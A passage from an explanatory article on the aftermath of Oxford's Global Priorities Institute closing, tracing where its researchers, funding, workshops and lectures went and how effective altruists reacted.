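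Eva Vivalt, who resigned as director eight months before the closure, also has her permanent job at the University of Toronto, in economics. The university's staff page, *Eva Vivalt*, still listed her as on leave in July 2025, but it may have been out of date, since it also had a COVID-19 banner. According to *Eva Vivalt*, a profile by the poverty research network J-PAL, she mainly studies cash transfers and the obstacles to basing policy on evidence. She also co-founded a platform that collects forecasts of research results, so her work still overlaps with GPI's last economics agenda, which included forecasting among its methods.

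That makes four former GPI philosophers who still do this kind of research at universities (Greaves, Mogensen, Thomas and Tarsney), with Saad as a probable fifth. None of the four has moved to an AI company, but they are a poor sample of the staff. The Global Priorities Institute listed the universities where its economics predocs went but gave no such list for its researchers. A full count would also include Adam Bales, Elliott Thornley, Lucius Caviola, David Thorstad, Patrick Butlin, Hayden Wilkinson and the economist Philip Trammell. Bales, Thornley, Caviola and Butlin had all been working on AI or digital minds, so AI organisations would presumably have been most interested in hiring them. The share of GPI's people who left academia could therefore be much higher than in the known cases.

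### The new group in London

GPRG is the closest thing GPI has to a successor. Good Ventures, Open Philanthropy's main backer, gave LSE's philosophy department $5.3 million to start it. It is based in LSE's Centre for Philosophy of Natural and Social Science. LSE calls the group's subject "ethical prioritisation" and wants the group to help individuals and institutions decide how to allocate resources.

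This is very near GPI's old purpose, but the order of topics has changed. According to Weinberg, GPRG will mainly study the largest challenges from transformative AI, meaning AI that could change society on the scale of the industrial revolution. It will also consider how to weigh the interests of humans, animals and perhaps artificial beings, and will do foundational work on value and rational choice. These topics match three of the four parts of GPI's last philosophy agenda, leaving out the ethics of the long-term future, the subject that made GPI known. Some of that subject will probably be covered under the other topics, since one reason to care about transformative AI is its effect on later generations.

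GPRG has not settled its agenda yet because it wants its two postdoctoral researchers to help set it. LSE has four years of funding for each. It asks them to spend at least half their time on the group's topics, as GPI did with its fellows, and to show that they can publish in top journals. The starting salary is between £43,277 and £49,573. Ideally they will begin in September 2027, more than two years after GPI closed.

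| | GPI | GPRG |
|---|---|---|
| Host | Faculty of Philosophy, Oxford | Centre for Philosophy of Natural and Social Science, LSE |
| Disciplines | Philosophy, economics and psychology | Philosophy |
| Researchers | 15 full-time in January 2022 | Two leaders, and two postdocs due in 2027 |
| Main known funding | About $17.6 million from Open Philanthropy, awarded 2018 to 2023 | $5.3 million from Good Ventures |

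GPRG may grow. Two postdocs at the top of the starting range would cost about £400,000 in salary over four years, roughly a tenth of the gift. Pensions, university overheads and the leaders' pay will add to that, but there should be money left for more posts or events.

Some of GPI's other research has moved to Toronto. Tarsney is on the core team of the Artificial Consciousness Initiative, which the university's philosophy department launched at about the same time as GPRG. Its director, the philosopher Andrew Y. Lee, wrote a paper about why consciousness makes things matter, which is on GPI's publication list. The group will study what would indicate that an AI system was conscious, what its experiences might be like and what people would owe it. It does not assume that any AI system is or will be conscious. It was also hiring postdocs in October 2026.

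The Toronto group has a large grant from Longview Philanthropy, so at least two funders are now paying for work that GPI used to do. Longview says in *Global Priorities Research* that it wants answers to "crucial considerations", questions whose answers could significantly change which causes it gives to, and that it wants to create academic resources that governments, students and other foundations can use. Artificial consciousness fits the first aim well, because if AI systems can suffer and there are going to be billions of them, a donor's whole ranking of causes might have to change.

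### Economics and psychology

Neither of the new groups is in economics or psychology, but most of the economics research connected with GPI was already happening elsewhere. In its closing notice, GPI listed 43 papers under six of its economics headings, including population, catastrophic risk and AI. Only 15 had an author marked as GPI staff. Affiliates at other universities wrote most of the rest, and none of those affiliates lost their jobs because of the closure.

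Economists did lose someone to organise them. Vivalt had planned a network of loosely affiliated economists who would hear from GPI about research and funding opportunities, and perhaps meet at an occasional workshop. Such a network costs very little, but somebody has to send the notices. The 14 predocs went on to universities including Berkeley, Stanford, MIT and Zurich, and some may well return to the subject as professors. For the next few years, though, they will work among economists who mostly have other interests.

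Psychology was much more fragile because it was in effect the work of one psychologist, Caviola, and his co-authors. He is an author of all 19 psychology papers listed in GPI's closing notice, on subjects from warnings about disasters to the welfare of AI systems. The research could move to any university that hired him, and would probably break up without him. Oxford has a new moral psychology lab at the Uehiro Oxford Institute, where researchers study topics such as moral reasoning and how people's values change. That overlaps with GPI's work, but none of the biographies of the lab's new staff mentions GPI.

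### Papers, workshops and lectures

Oxford University Press published *Essays on Longtermism* in 2025, the year GPI closed, and the book is partly a collection of GPI's own work. It includes the case for strong longtermism and a chapter by Tarsney and Wilkinson on what happens to longtermism if the world is infinite. In another chapter, Thornley and the researcher Carl Shulman ask how much governments should pay to prevent catastrophes, and give longtermism only a limited role in the answer. The book gives newcomers the arguments on both sides in one place, and it can stay in print without GPI.

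When it closed, GPI listed eight more papers as forthcoming in journals such as *Ergo* and the *Annual Review of Economics*. Papers in philosophy and economics can take years to get through review, so GPI's will probably keep appearing for some time even if their authors have moved on to other work. A steady flow of them in 2026 is therefore weak evidence that the research is continuing.

The workshops are better evidence, since someone has to organise each one. The Oxford Workshop on Global Priorities Research was due to meet for the 16th time in June 2026, with two organisers from Oxford. The advance notice on PhilEvents listed 23 speakers. Five were from Oxford, three from LSE, and the other 15 from 14 institutions as far away as Hong Kong and Western Australia. All were at universities except one, who worked at Eleos AI Research, a nonprofit that studies the welfare of AI systems.

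Mogensen has also started a second series, with the first London workshop at LSE on 16 and 17 December 2026. PhilEvents lists eight speakers so far for the *1st London Workshop on Global Priorities Research*. Two of them, Greaves and Tarsney, are former GPI staff, and four more appear in GPI's list of publications. Jonathan Birch and Jeff Sebo wrote about AI welfare with Butlin, Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini wrote about catastrophic AI risk with Bales, and Harry Lloyd contributed a working paper on discounting the future. At least six of the eight therefore had a connection with GPI. The topics are almost the same as at the Oxford workshop, but Mogensen's announcement lists "foundational topics relevant to ethical prioritisation" instead of naming the long-term future.

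The future of the lectures named after Derek Parfit is less clear. Jacob Nebel of Princeton gave the last known one in June 2025, weeks before GPI closed. It was about the procreation asymmetry, the common belief that it is wrong to create a miserable person but that there is no similar duty to create a happy one. The lecture is listed among the staff highlights in the Uehiro Oxford Institute's *Annual report 2025-26* (2026), which describes the series in the present tense and still gives its aim as encouraging global priorities research. This suggests that the Uehiro Oxford Institute has taken over the series or plans to, though it would take another lecture to confirm that.

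If it has, the lectures have gone to a much broader institution. The Uehiro Oxford Institute opened in October 2024 with a gift from a Japanese foundation and replaced the university's older centre for practical ethics. Oxford Humanities listed its subjects as pandemics, climate change, poverty, migration and new technologies. The institute is growing, with five new postdocs in its latest year, and Oxford's philosophers can evidently still raise money for practical ethics and hire people to do it. But the five postdocs work on predictive technologies, moral psychology and reducing the use of prison, and none has a job that is mainly about choosing between causes.

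### How effective altruists took the news

One user of an effective altruism forum was surprised that nobody had raised GPI's closure, given how much the institute had done to make the movement's questions respectable in universities. The user thought effective altruism had now lost its place at Oxford University, apart from the shared offices in Trajan House. They saw both advantages and drawbacks in no longer being tied to one university.

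Others thought this went too far. One pointed out that the city still had one of the highest concentrations of effective altruists in the world. Another listed groups that remained: Forethought, a research organisation formerly part of Effective Ventures; an AI governance initiative at the university's Oxford Martin School; and the student group EA Oxford. The first user replied that Forethought was now separate, that the AI governance initiative employed a few people from FHI but had no formal link to the movement, and that a student society was not the kind of group the post was about.

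The first user was right on the narrow point, because none of those groups was a university institute that had grown out of effective altruism. But the post made the break sound more complete than it was. Three of GPI's philosophers were still on the faculty's staff list that November, Greaves is a professor there, and people at Oxford were organising the next workshop.

In the same discussion, someone asked whether a donor who missed GPI should give to Forethought. The first user answered that Forethought had turned to artificial general intelligence, AI that can do most things people can, and no longer did work like GPI's. None of the other organisations that GPI had recommended worked directly on the philosophy of choosing between causes either. The first user mainly recommended giving to groups such as GiveWell and Giving What We Can, which do at least some research, but said a donor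 could also follow individual researchers and ask whether they needed support.

GPRG has since eased part of this worry, because its stated subject is choosing between causes. But its main emphasis is also AI. A philosopher who wants to spend four years on population ethics unrelated to AI has a better chance there than at Forethought, but may lose out to an applicant who can work on AI.

Open Philanthropy, the movement's largest funder, also ended its team for setting priorities among global catastrophic risks in mid-2025. Ozzie, another forum user, had heard this, and the team's last leader confirmed it in reply. The leader explained that, despite its name, the team had mostly helped other teams with their projects and tried to improve how those teams judged grants. The grantmakers for each risk knew their own fields and the people in them much better, so a separate team of generalists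 had little to add. Open Philanthropy's leaders decided that the team's members would be more useful elsewhere.

A second team, which had studied broad questions about how the world might go, wound down in the second half of the year because its members left for other jobs. According to the former leader, the catastrophic-risk side of the organisation then had little capacity for pure research.

One commenter doubted that any of this meant less thinking about priorities, and the former leader's explanation that the team had done little of it anyway supports that doubt. Ozzie replied that some large projects on how to prioritise between risks would need a whole team, and that it was unclear who could now take them on. GPI might once have done so, although its fellows mostly wrote journal papers and were never set up to advise a grantmaker.

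### Whether the field still needs a centre

The case that global priorities research can do without a central institute is strongest in economics, where outsiders were already writing most of the papers. The workshops also support it, since philosophers from 16 institutions can meet for two days in June without an institute paying their salaries.

GPI's staff wrote or co-wrote about five in six of the roughly 100 philosophy papers listed in its closing notice, including all 22 on AI risk and digital minds, the newest subjects. The list exaggerates GPI's share because it omits philosophers elsewhere who wrote on the same questions but never used GPI's working paper series. The economics list has the same flaw, but GPI's staff still account for only about a third of it.

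Many of the people in the present network also met through GPI. The December speaker list shows that the network can fill a programme in a new city and that it still consists largely of people GPI employed, published or worked with. Established professors can rely on those connections for years, but it is harder to see where the next group of researchers will come from. GPI funded dozens of postdocs, brought in graduate students each summer and trained economists before their PhDs. In describing the London and Toronto groups, Weinberg mentions postdoctoral jobs but no programme for students.

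On balance, the field has lost more in training than in research. Its leading philosophers have found posts, and donors are again funding their work, though on a smaller scale and with more focus on AI. A graduate student who became interested in these questions in 2019 could apply to spend a summer at GPI, then apply for a four-year job there alongside economists. Students starting out in 2026 can attend a workshop and compete for a few posts in London or Toronto.
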